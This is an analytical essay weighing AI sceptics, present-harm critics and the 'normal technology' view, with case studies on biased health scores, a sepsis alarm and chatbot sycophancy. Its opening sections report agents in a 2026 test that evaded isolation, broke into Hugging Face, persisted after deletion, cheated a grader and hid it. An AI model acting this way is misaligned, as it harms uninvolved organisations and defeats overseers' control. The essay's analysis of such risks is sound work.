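In July 2026 OpenAI tested a large group of agents on a benchmark that asked each of them to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but around 1,200 of them left each other messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, according to *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch. About 700 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained administrator access to several of its server clusters and built programs that relaunched themselves after deletion.

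LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents and calls them "totally preventable". He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Less than two weeks later, he said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Jordan blames "bad engineering practices" and says that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong.

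The details of the case support much of this. OpenAI says its monitors, which track a model's reasoning, would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance, but it had not used them on these deliberately lax tests. Hugging Face recommends standard security practices, such as isolated test environments and short-lived credentials with narrow access. The Batch concludes that the solution is better software engineering and safety practice, not a pause in development.

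This argument is based on residual risk, and it applies to future as well as present harm because it assumes that later faults will be as fixable as today's. But a preventable accident can still be likely. Expected harm depends on what companies do, and LeCun himself says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the people in charge of some of the most capable systems are bad at what is supposed to keep the risk low. That is a good reason to blame the companies instead of the machines, but it doesn't justify having zero concerns.

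His remark that the agents did as they were told is also too simple. The Batch reports that the agents that broke in recognised the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical, and went ahead anyway. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, and kept attacking to find out how to hide the cheating from a check that OpenAI's grader did not actually perform. Nobody told the agents to break in, but OpenAI says one cause was training that reinforced cheating. A tighter sandbox would contain such an agent without removing its tendency to cheat, and a customer who lets an agent send email and spend money is deliberately letting it act outside the sandbox.

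Hugging Face could analyse 17,600 actions that the agents took in its systems during the break-in, but other faults are invisible to the operator. Suppose a lender's scoring model handles 1,000 applicants. It approves 600, of whom 30 fail to repay, and rejects 400, of whom 300 would have repaid. The lender sees a default rate of 5% and concludes that the model works well. It doesn't see the 300 mistaken rejections, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An engineer could detect the fault by approving some of the rejected applicants at random and waiting to see whether they repay, but each default would cost the lender money, which gives it a reason not to run the test.

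The argument that engineers will fix it is therefore strongest where the people able to fix a fault can see it and also suffer from it. Aviation comes close to this, because everyone notices a crash, outside investigators look for the cause, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. LeCun makes his comparison with jets conditional on proper safety standards, and the lender in the example has nothing like them. Agents can also hide faults. The Batch describes one that completed a task by using somebody else's test cryptocurrency and did not mention it afterwards.

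### What systems can do and what they have done

Sceptics also complain that people infer harm from what a system can do in a demonstration, without checking what happens when people use it. Ng's best example is that many people expect programmers to lose their jobs because coding agents have improved quickly. In The Batch's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (May 2026), he replied that hiring of software engineers remained strong and that US unemployment was 4.3%. He thinks some companies that hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for the layoffs because doing so makes them look smart.

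This argument is about probability, since a capability is only one step toward a harm. The principle is sound and applies to claims about present harm as well as forecasts, but Ng's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Another article in the same issue mentions Stanford economists who found falling employment among workers whose jobs AI may affect, including software developers, and a Brookings study in which companies that invested in AI hired more workers. The newsletter describes these signals as conflicting. A national unemployment rate could easily fail to reflect a bad year for junior programmers.

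In computer security, the distinction between a demonstration and real use is no longer entirely clear. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers while taking a test, and OpenAI says it has notified dozens of organisations adversely affected by its agents.

LeCun also argues that present systems are too limited to do what people fear. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said in Seoul that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) that he contrasted AI's ability to prove theorems and pass professional exams with robots' struggle to do household chores that many ten-year-olds manage without training. He also said that outside mathematics and software AI only reproduces knowledge people already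 have, and that it improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule humanity. This is again an argument about probability, and mainly about future harm.

Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI would depend on people until mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them. This part of their argument still holds after the progress of 2026, because the world is nowhere near that level of automation. They called each major step towards it a checkpoint at which people could intervene.

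The claim about reproducing known facts has held up less well. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the $1 million problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. LeCun's exception for mathematics covers that result, but not a biology result later that month, when Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had made a discovery about enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The leader of a Copenhagen team that had studied these enzymes for four years says the agents found the same system his team had already found but not yet published. The team had shared its drafts with Claude, which leaves some doubt about how independent the discovery was, though Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts.

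The exception for software is also larger than it sounds. Banks and hospitals run on software, so a system that is good at little else can still do a lot of damage, and it may not need exceptional skill. The Batch notes that a skilled human could have found the flaws at Hugging Face, and that the intrusion worked because the agents made so many attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is then

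1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts on the same server are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, the limited intelligence of each agent does not cap the harm from running 700 agents.

Unlike LeCun, Bengio says that humanity is "losing control" of AI and that autonomous agents are the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LeCun's argument that AI's capabilities are limited is still a good answer if "losing control" means that machines are about to run the world, but not if it means that companies cannot reliably keep their agents out of other people's computers.

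### Who gains from a warning

In September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that talk of extinction is "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry encourages it to win publicity and shape regulation. He also said in his 2023 statement to the Senate forum that large companies use fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Big companies can afford compliance departments that start-ups can't, and a rule against releasing models openly would remove some of the big companies' cheapest competition.

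He has also described how fear could raise prices. Business software often costs $100 to $1,000 per user each year, but a customer who believes that AI can replace an employee who earns $100,000, or make that employee 50% more productive, may find $10,000 reasonable. Jordan suspects a different motive. He expects AI companies to list on the stock market, where they will have to explain missed targets every quarter, and thinks "we're saving humanity" will be a ready-made excuse. Ng described a non-financial motive in a 2024 letter in The Batch, where he wrote that some people began with mild statements about AI's dangers, received attention and praise for them, and became more alarmist over time.

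The criterion here is how much evidence to demand, and the argument applies to warnings about present and future harm alike. How far it can go is a matter of probability theory. A warning should multiply the odds that a danger is real by

P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should not change anyone's estimate of the danger in either direction. A self-interested warning is therefore not a sign that the danger is absent. The case for concern about agents also now rests partly on records from Hugging Face, the victim, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the abilities of OpenAI's models.

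LeCun and Ng disagree about who benefits from talk of AI killing everyone. LeCun calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", while Ng thinks it helps to sell the product. Both could be right if fear hurts the industry as a whole but helps the few leading firms, though neither has shown this. The alarm of autumn 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Ng sees the wave of alarm that followed as a campaign, but Constantin's outlet investigated and found imitation rather than coordination. Marcus thinks Coxon's forecast is wrong but defends him as a witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe.

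The sceptics have interests of their own. LeCun was raising $1 billion for AMI Labs in June 2026 while he called a rival company a failure and warned of a bubble (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). AMI Labs builds "world models", which predict how the physical world responds to actions, and LeCun calls large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His company looks better to investors when language models look weak. Ng's newsletter advertises courses and conferences for AI developers. Bengio has a stake too, since he runs a non-profit that has received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany to build trustworthy AI, though Jordan largely exempts him from criticism because he works directly on safety. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave hardly any experts to consult.

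### The cost of delay

Ng's last argument is that exaggerated fear of a technology can lead to deaths. He says that oil companies worked to create overblown worries about nuclear power, that these worries held back the building of plants, and that pollution from other energy sources then caused millions of premature deaths. He doesn't want fear of AI to cause similar harm to people who would benefit from faster development. LeCun is harsher, saying in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) that anyone who blocks an AI because they think it is dangerous is living in medieval obscurantism.

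Researchers who hold this view judge a system by its marginal risk and count lost benefits as harm. Their argument is mostly about the future, but it applies now wherever a useful system is ready and a rule keeps it from patients or drivers. The strength of the argument depends on the numbers. Suppose a medical system would save 1,000 lives a year and a rule delays it by six months, so 500 people die whom it would have saved. If the rule also makes an accident that would kill a million people less likely, it saves as many lives on average as the delay loses when it lowers the chance of that accident by 0.05 percentage points. Sceptics will doubt that any rule lowers the chance that much, while worried researchers will think that several would.

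The nuclear comparison is persuasive because people can estimate how many deaths the alternative, burning coal, caused. Nobody has a comparable figure for slower AI development. Ng also leaves out the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which frightened many people regardless of what the oil companies did. An AI industry that wants to avoid the fate of nuclear power therefore has a strong reason to prevent its first large accident.

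Holding a system back does not always waste its abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a small number of companies, saying it was too powerful for general use. Those companies used it to find security holes, so they got some of the benefit before attackers could use the same tool. But the restriction also meant that few outsiders could check Anthropic's description of the model.

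Ng proposes limiting applications that harm people and leaving the development of the technology alone. That works for a scoring model with a single use, since a regulator can forbid lenders to use it. It works less well for general-purpose agents, because an agent that helps defenders find security holes can also help attackers find them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so there was no application to limit.

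## The view that harm already being done is understated

Ng would limit harmful applications but not the technology itself. Another group of researchers thinks that companies already run many such applications and that hardly anyone limits them, partly because of talk about future dangers.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired Gebru in 2020 over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, Alex Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at Gebru's institute, and Deborah Raji is a computer scientist who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems.

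Most people who hold this view are as dismissive as LeCun of predictions that machines will take over. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats a judgment from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that the evidence for such scenarios is thin or "even nonexistent". But while LeCun and Ng conclude that people should be less alarmed about AI, Bender and Hanna want them to be alarmed about different things. In KIRO 7's television report *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender asked regulators to attend to "the real harms" and named damage to the environment, labour, education and health care.

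Researchers who hold this view believe that systems fail in use more often than their makers' tests suggest. They also believe that the resulting harm gets too little attention, though this is harder to check.

### How a system passes its tests and fails in use

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that most machine learning researchers wrongly treat a good score as enough evidence for claims about social benefit.

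A benchmark score may be a poor measure of performance on the task people care about. Raji, Bender, Hanna and two colleagues argued this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), objecting to the use of a limited collection of images or sentences as a measure of general ability. The score can also be too high if the model was trained on the test questions, since it may do well on them without being able to answer new ones. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field neglects basic practices such as not testing a model on its training data.

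An average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would not have known about this gap. In *Oversight of AI*, her 2024 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell therefore asks developers to report results separately for each group and each use.

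People often can't tell when a system has harmed them. Robert Williams found out that face recognition had misidentified him because Detroit police arrested him for a theft he had not committed. He sued, and in 2024 the city settled and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. But a patient whom a model ranks too low for extra care isn't told, so she doesn't know to contest the ranking, and her case won't appear in any incident database.

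Kou and colleagues use "dead zone of accountability" for the parts of machine learning that are hard to scrutinize. They study research papers, whose authors win funding and influence by promising social benefits and answer to nobody if the benefits never appear. They explain why nobody would notice harm caused by these promises but don't measure it, and they leave it to later work to trace how a particular promise leads to a particular harm.

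### Systems that do not work as claimed

Raji, Kumar and colleagues gave this view its bluntest statement in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They complained that people who debate the ethics of AI usually take for granted that the system works, and ask only whether its use is fair or its power dangerous. Many systems, they argued, simply don't do what the seller claims. They sorted the failures they found by cause:

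- The task is impossible, such as reading criminality from a face.
- The engineers made a mistake, for example by choosing poor data or the wrong goal.
- The system worked in the laboratory but failed after release, when conditions changed or people used it in unexpected ways.
- The seller exaggerated or invented what it could do.

A regulator can act against a product that doesn't work without settling any deep question about AI, because laws on consumer protection and defective products already apply. Gebru still makes a similar argument in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she accuses company leaders of advertising "superintelligent" machines when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and of lobbying for self-regulation so that existing laws won't make them liable.

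Raji and colleagues showed that such failures are varied and easy to find, but not what share of deployed systems fail, because the cases that reach the press are not a random sample. The group's descriptions of language models are also dated. In early 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason at all. That is hard to maintain now that OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But greater ability doesn't help when a system is given the wrong goal, and the best-documented case of harm from a medical algorithm involved a model that performed its assigned task well.

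### A health-care score with the wrong target

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained one such product's inputs and scores, together with the patients' later health and costs. Outsiders rarely get such data. The records ran from 2013 to 2015 and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically put forward for the programme, while those with somewhat lower scores depended on their doctor's judgment.

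The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's costs, without using race as an input. The predictions were good, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

Cost is a poor stand-in for need, because a sick person who has trouble getting to a doctor costs less than an equally sick person who doesn't. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

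A benchmark for predicting cost would not have revealed the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues told the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the number of extra illnesses among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. In a letter, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, to stop using the product unless the company could show that it didn't discriminate.

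The result is solid evidence about who got access to extra care, but we can't tell from it how many people became sicker or died for lack of that care. The industry estimated that tools of this kind covered 200 million Americans a year. At that scale, even a small injury rate would mean many injuries, though Obermeyer and colleagues examined only one product.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

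Sepsis is the body's extreme reaction to an infection and can kill within days unless treated quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, sold hospitals a model that monitored patients' records and raised an alarm when sepsis seemed likely. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but because it was proprietary, few outsiders had checked it before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic has since changed the model, so this case is also historical.

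Wong and colleagues ran the test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured how often the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. With an alarm threshold in the range that Epic recommended, their figures work out as follows:

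| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alarm in eight was correct. Even the correct alarms often gave doctors no new information. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alarms for each patient they might have treated sooner.

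The same table shows how overall accuracy can mislead. The model was right on 80% of the stays, but a program that never raised an alarm would have been right on 93%, because sepsis is uncommon. Mitchell asks legislators not to write "accuracy" into law for this kind of reason. When a missed illness is the main danger, the useful measure is the share of real cases the system catches, which here was 33%.

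Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before relying on it. Results from one hospital don't show how the model performed elsewhere, and Wong and colleagues didn't count deaths. But the objection implies that the published figures were a poor guide to how the model would perform as delivered. Casey Ross reported in STAT in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients first.

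### Chatbots and people in distress

The group's best evidence comes from scoring models, but its members also think general-purpose chatbots do harm that AI researchers neglect. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this complaint in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. When someone in the audience objected that everyone knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, Tufekci replied, "I don't really see these discussions."

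OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, closely fits the group's account of how tests mislead. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well on its standard tests and that people in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the signal rewarded flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, after users had complained publicly.

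Six months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI published nothing from which anyone could calculate how often the chatbot harms or helps them, but invented rates can illustrate the possible scale. If it made matters worse for one in a thousand, that would be 1,200 people a week. If it also led one in a hundred to get help they would not otherwise have got, that would be 12,000.

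Courts are now being asked who is responsible for such harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replied that November, denying that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that his use had violated its terms. Calling such a case misuse shifts responsibility from the company to the user, here a child in crisis.

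In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says she sees no reasonable use for chatbots, partly because someone who asks one a medical question loses the chance to judge where each piece of information comes from, or to meet other patients on a forum. She accepts automatic transcription, since a journalist can compare the transcript with the recording. Whether the user can check the output is a good test, but it doesn't support rejecting chatbots altogether, because a programmer can run the code a chatbot writes and a mathematician can check its proof.

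### Who is harmed, who agreed and who answers

These researchers think a system can't be judged by its expected harm alone. Mitchell starts by distinguishing the people who supply the data, build the system, deploy it, use it, or have it applied to them "whether or not they chose to". She asks developers to think through, before they build anything, what each group stands to gain or lose from both intended and unintended uses. She also wants regulation to specify what someone harmed by AI should do and who is at fault.

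The patients in the Obermeyer case did not agree to the health-care score and had no way to appeal it. People chose to use ChatGPT, though they could hardly have known about its flattery. The health-care score is therefore worse in terms of consent, even if the chatbot hurts more people.

Bender argues that the technology is used more on people whom society treats as less than fully human, and that people who never experience this know less about it. This may help explain why women in the UCL survey named bias as their main worry twice as often as men. It is also why Bender wants policy debates to centre on people who have lost jobs or live near data centres. Their testimony can reveal a harm that no developer thought to measure, but not how common it is.

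A company's choice of words can also obscure who is responsible. Bender objects to saying that "AI" needs data or drinks water, because people decided to collect the data and use the water. Gebru told The Markup that describing models as intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, extend the point to risk. They think experts favour technical repairs over rights and compensation when they treat risk as a property of a model. An 84% reduction in bias, for example, does not help the patients whom the old score already passed over.

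### Are these faults fixable?

LeCun said engineers can prevent break-ins like the agents', and his point seems to apply to these faults too. The developer of the health-care score found a better target, Epic rebuilt its alarm, and OpenAI withdrew its update, none of which required a scientific breakthrough.

But the delays differed widely. OpenAI acted within days because its users could see the flattery and post examples of it. Epic overhauled its model more than a year after Wong and colleagues published, and the hospital had been using the model since at least 2018. The bias in the health-care score was present in data from 2013 and became public in 2019 only because outsiders obtained records that companies usually keep private. Like the lender's mistaken rejections, faults that patients can't see may last for years.

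Companies also have little reason to look for harm. Mitchell told the Senate that Google's system of promotions and raises pushed staff to launch products, and that in technology companies "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She wants the law to require developers to document what they checked before release.

### Would people do better?

A more difficult objection is that the people who would make the decisions instead of a flawed system are often flawed too. Obermeyer and colleagues have some evidence on this. Doctors at the hospital could refer patients whom the software had not selected automatically, but their choices corrected only a small part of its bias. An algorithm with a better target would have corrected much more. The finding counts against the original product, but also against simply going back to human judgment.

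Critics in this group seldom compare the harms of AI systems with those that occurred without them. Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American, list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and wage theft by management software, but they don't say how often police officers, landlords and managers did the same things without AI. Without that baseline, their list shows that the harms exist but not that AI increased them.

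Part of this dispute is about the right baseline. The same article mentions companies that offer chatbots as a remedy for shortages of teachers, doctors and legal aid lawyers. A supporter compares the chatbot with the help a poor client gets now, which may be none. Hanna and Bender compare it with a lawyer paid for by society, and they fear that a cheap substitute will make such funding less likely. The chatbot could therefore reduce the risk for today's client but increase it for clients in ten years, if it gives governments an excuse to cut legal aid. Nobody has good evidence about the effect on future clients.

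Even a system that outperforms the average person may leave the people it harms with less recourse. A patient injured by a doctor can complain about the doctor or sue. If a model contributed to the injury, the hospital may blame the vendor, and the vendor may blame the hospital's configuration, much as Epic did. Someone who counts only injuries will choose the system that causes fewer. Mitchell's criteria would also allow that choice, but only if injured people had a way to seek redress.

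### Does the future crowd out the present?

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked guests at a forum on AI for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Hanna told KQED that this was the wrong question at a time when people were already making fake sexual images of children and armies were using automated systems to pick targets. In a 2023 editorial, Nature criticized doomsday talk for encouraging countries to race for such a powerful technology and for letting a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

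Gebru thinks the talk serves those executives. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026), she says their coded message is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. Ng makes much the same accusation, and both accusations have the same weakness, because a warning can be true even if it serves the person giving it.

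In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harm, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which they still rated as the greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that individuals worry less about one risk when they worry more about another. It is weaker evidence about legislators, whose time is limited.

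The UCL survey also suggests that researchers are not very distracted, since only 3.4% of their answers named existential risk. The journalist Alex Reisner, whom Landymore quotes, similarly noticed that many developers at NeurIPS were working on tangible problems, while the most prominent people talked about imagined ones. If so, the distraction is mainly in public debate, where Bender and Gebru say it does its damage.

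The break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to separate present harm from future harm. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treats them as a warning of worse to come. Bender and colleagues instead recommend an essay in which Eryk Salvaggio disputes the claim that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". But the victims were organisations that had not agreed to a test, and their losses don't depend on whether anyone calls the agents rogue or faulty. By Bender and colleagues' own criteria, this is present harm, and a company should answer for it. Dismissing the whole subject as hype makes it harder to argue that the company is responsible.

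Mitchell is the least inclined to make people choose between addressing current harms and existential risk. She told the Senate that the solutions for both are "largely the same", because developers who study how training data shapes a model's behaviour can predict both discrimination and deception. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues argued that the risk to people grows as they give a system more control, which applies to both current and future agents.

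The overlap has limits. OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to training that rewarded cheating, so inspecting the text they had learned from might not have predicted the break-ins. Requiring hospitals to test a sepsis alarm on their own patients does nothing to contain an agent. But Mitchell's proposals for outside audits and stronger whistleblower protection would help against both kinds of harm.

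## The view that the risks are serious but of an ordinary kind

Governments already use outside audits and whistleblower protection to regulate banks and drug makers. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think that AI mostly needs ordinary tools of this sort. They made the case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay whose title has become the name of the view. (The UCL team used the same phrase for the way researchers tend to see AI.)

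Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, as they do electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that its effects will be small. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal doesn't mean "mundane or predictable". They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that acts for itself and may escape human control. Their claim is partly a description of AI today, partly a prediction about the foreseeable future and partly advice about how to treat AI. Some critics accept one part and reject another.

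### Why adoption takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Large language models are a method, and a program that uses one to summarise patients' records is a product. The program affects patients only after a hospital has bought it, trained staff to use it and decided who answers for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks both arise mainly from use, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden jump in harm.

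Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers. The two saw a similar lag in generative AI. One study found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that AI made work about a quarter more productive when people used it, and that the overall gain was small because they used it so little.

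Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in a few hours because it could play against itself and losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars also improve through practice, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap". According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre, they and several coauthors now suggest that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten may look impressive in a test, but a travel agency couldn't let it work unsupervised.

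Some of their evidence comes from programs that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. In earlier work with colleagues, they collected about 50 such uses. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

This is good evidence that organisations are slow to adopt new methods, but not very reassuring about harm. A simple formula can keep someone in jail as easily as a complex one, and simple ones are widely used. However old the mathematics is, the expected harm depends on how many people the formulas score and how often they are wrong.

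Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is Epic's sepsis alarm, which missed two thirds of cases at the University of Michigan's hospital. They explain that Epic trained the model partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This information made the model look accurate in testing but was no use for an early warning. They think such hidden errors are a major reason complex models spread slowly in high-stakes work, but this model spread widely anyway. A company that already runs a hospital's record system can apparently add a new model without much of the delay they expect.

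### Five kinds of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the companies that develop and deploy AI responsible for preventing accidents, and they expect much of the incentive to come from the market. Their example is driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety results and the most commercial success. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its driverless car unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. These are too few companies to prove that safety causes success, but the explanation is plausible because crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company.

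Those who hold this view admit that social media turned out differently from cars. People blame its recommendation algorithms for many harms, but researchers still disagree about which harms the algorithms cause, so companies have had less reason to fix them. Chatbots that talk to people in distress seem closer to social media than to cars in this respect, so we can't rely on the market to make them safe.

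Narayanan and Kapoor use "arms race" to mean competition that leads companies or countries to deploy AI without adequate oversight. They consider this an old problem. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety while other people suffered the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. They therefore recommend separate rules for each industry. They see less reason for a race between countries, because accidents with unsafe systems mostly hurt people in the country that deploys them, as with nuclear power. They exclude military AI from the analysis, which is a large omission because an army's mistakes often kill people in other countries.

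On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks information about how its output will be used. A fraudster who wants a persuasive email makes the same request as an honest marketer. Training models to refuse harmful requests will therefore either block legitimate uses or fail to stop determined criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be where an attack would do its damage. Against scam emails, these include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training.

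Suppose criminals send 1 million scam emails a day and filters stop 99% of them, so 10,000 arrive. If AI lets the criminals send 10 million, 100,000 arrive. Suppose stricter models would reduce the number sent by only a fifth, because most criminals would switch to a model that doesn't refuse. Then 80,000 would still arrive. Filters that stopped 99.9% of the 10 million would bring the number back to 10,000, no matter who or what wrote the emails, but defenders would have to cut their failure rate from 1% to 0.1% just to get back to that level.

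Misalignment means that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happens, but call *catastrophic* misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and astronomers resolved the uncertainty with further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call nuclear war speculative, because no measurement made now could settle whether it will happen.

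Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that catastrophic misalignment is real because organisations give a system more power only after it has behaved well with less. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job. Some systems might behave well only until they had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it.

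A speculative risk may still deserve serious attention. Astronomers were right to keep tracking the asteroid, even though its true risk might have been zero. A 2% chance of disaster adds the same amount to expected harm whether the uncertainty comes from poor measurements or from an unpredictable world. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. The distinction between the two sources of uncertainty does support funding research that could resolve it, which they recommend.

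The last kind of risk is harm to society, including entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and large job losses in particular occupations. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that these risks are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. The Industrial Revolution caused exploitation and inequality even though its machines worked as intended, and the paper predicts that people and organisations will do similar damage by using AI in their own interests.

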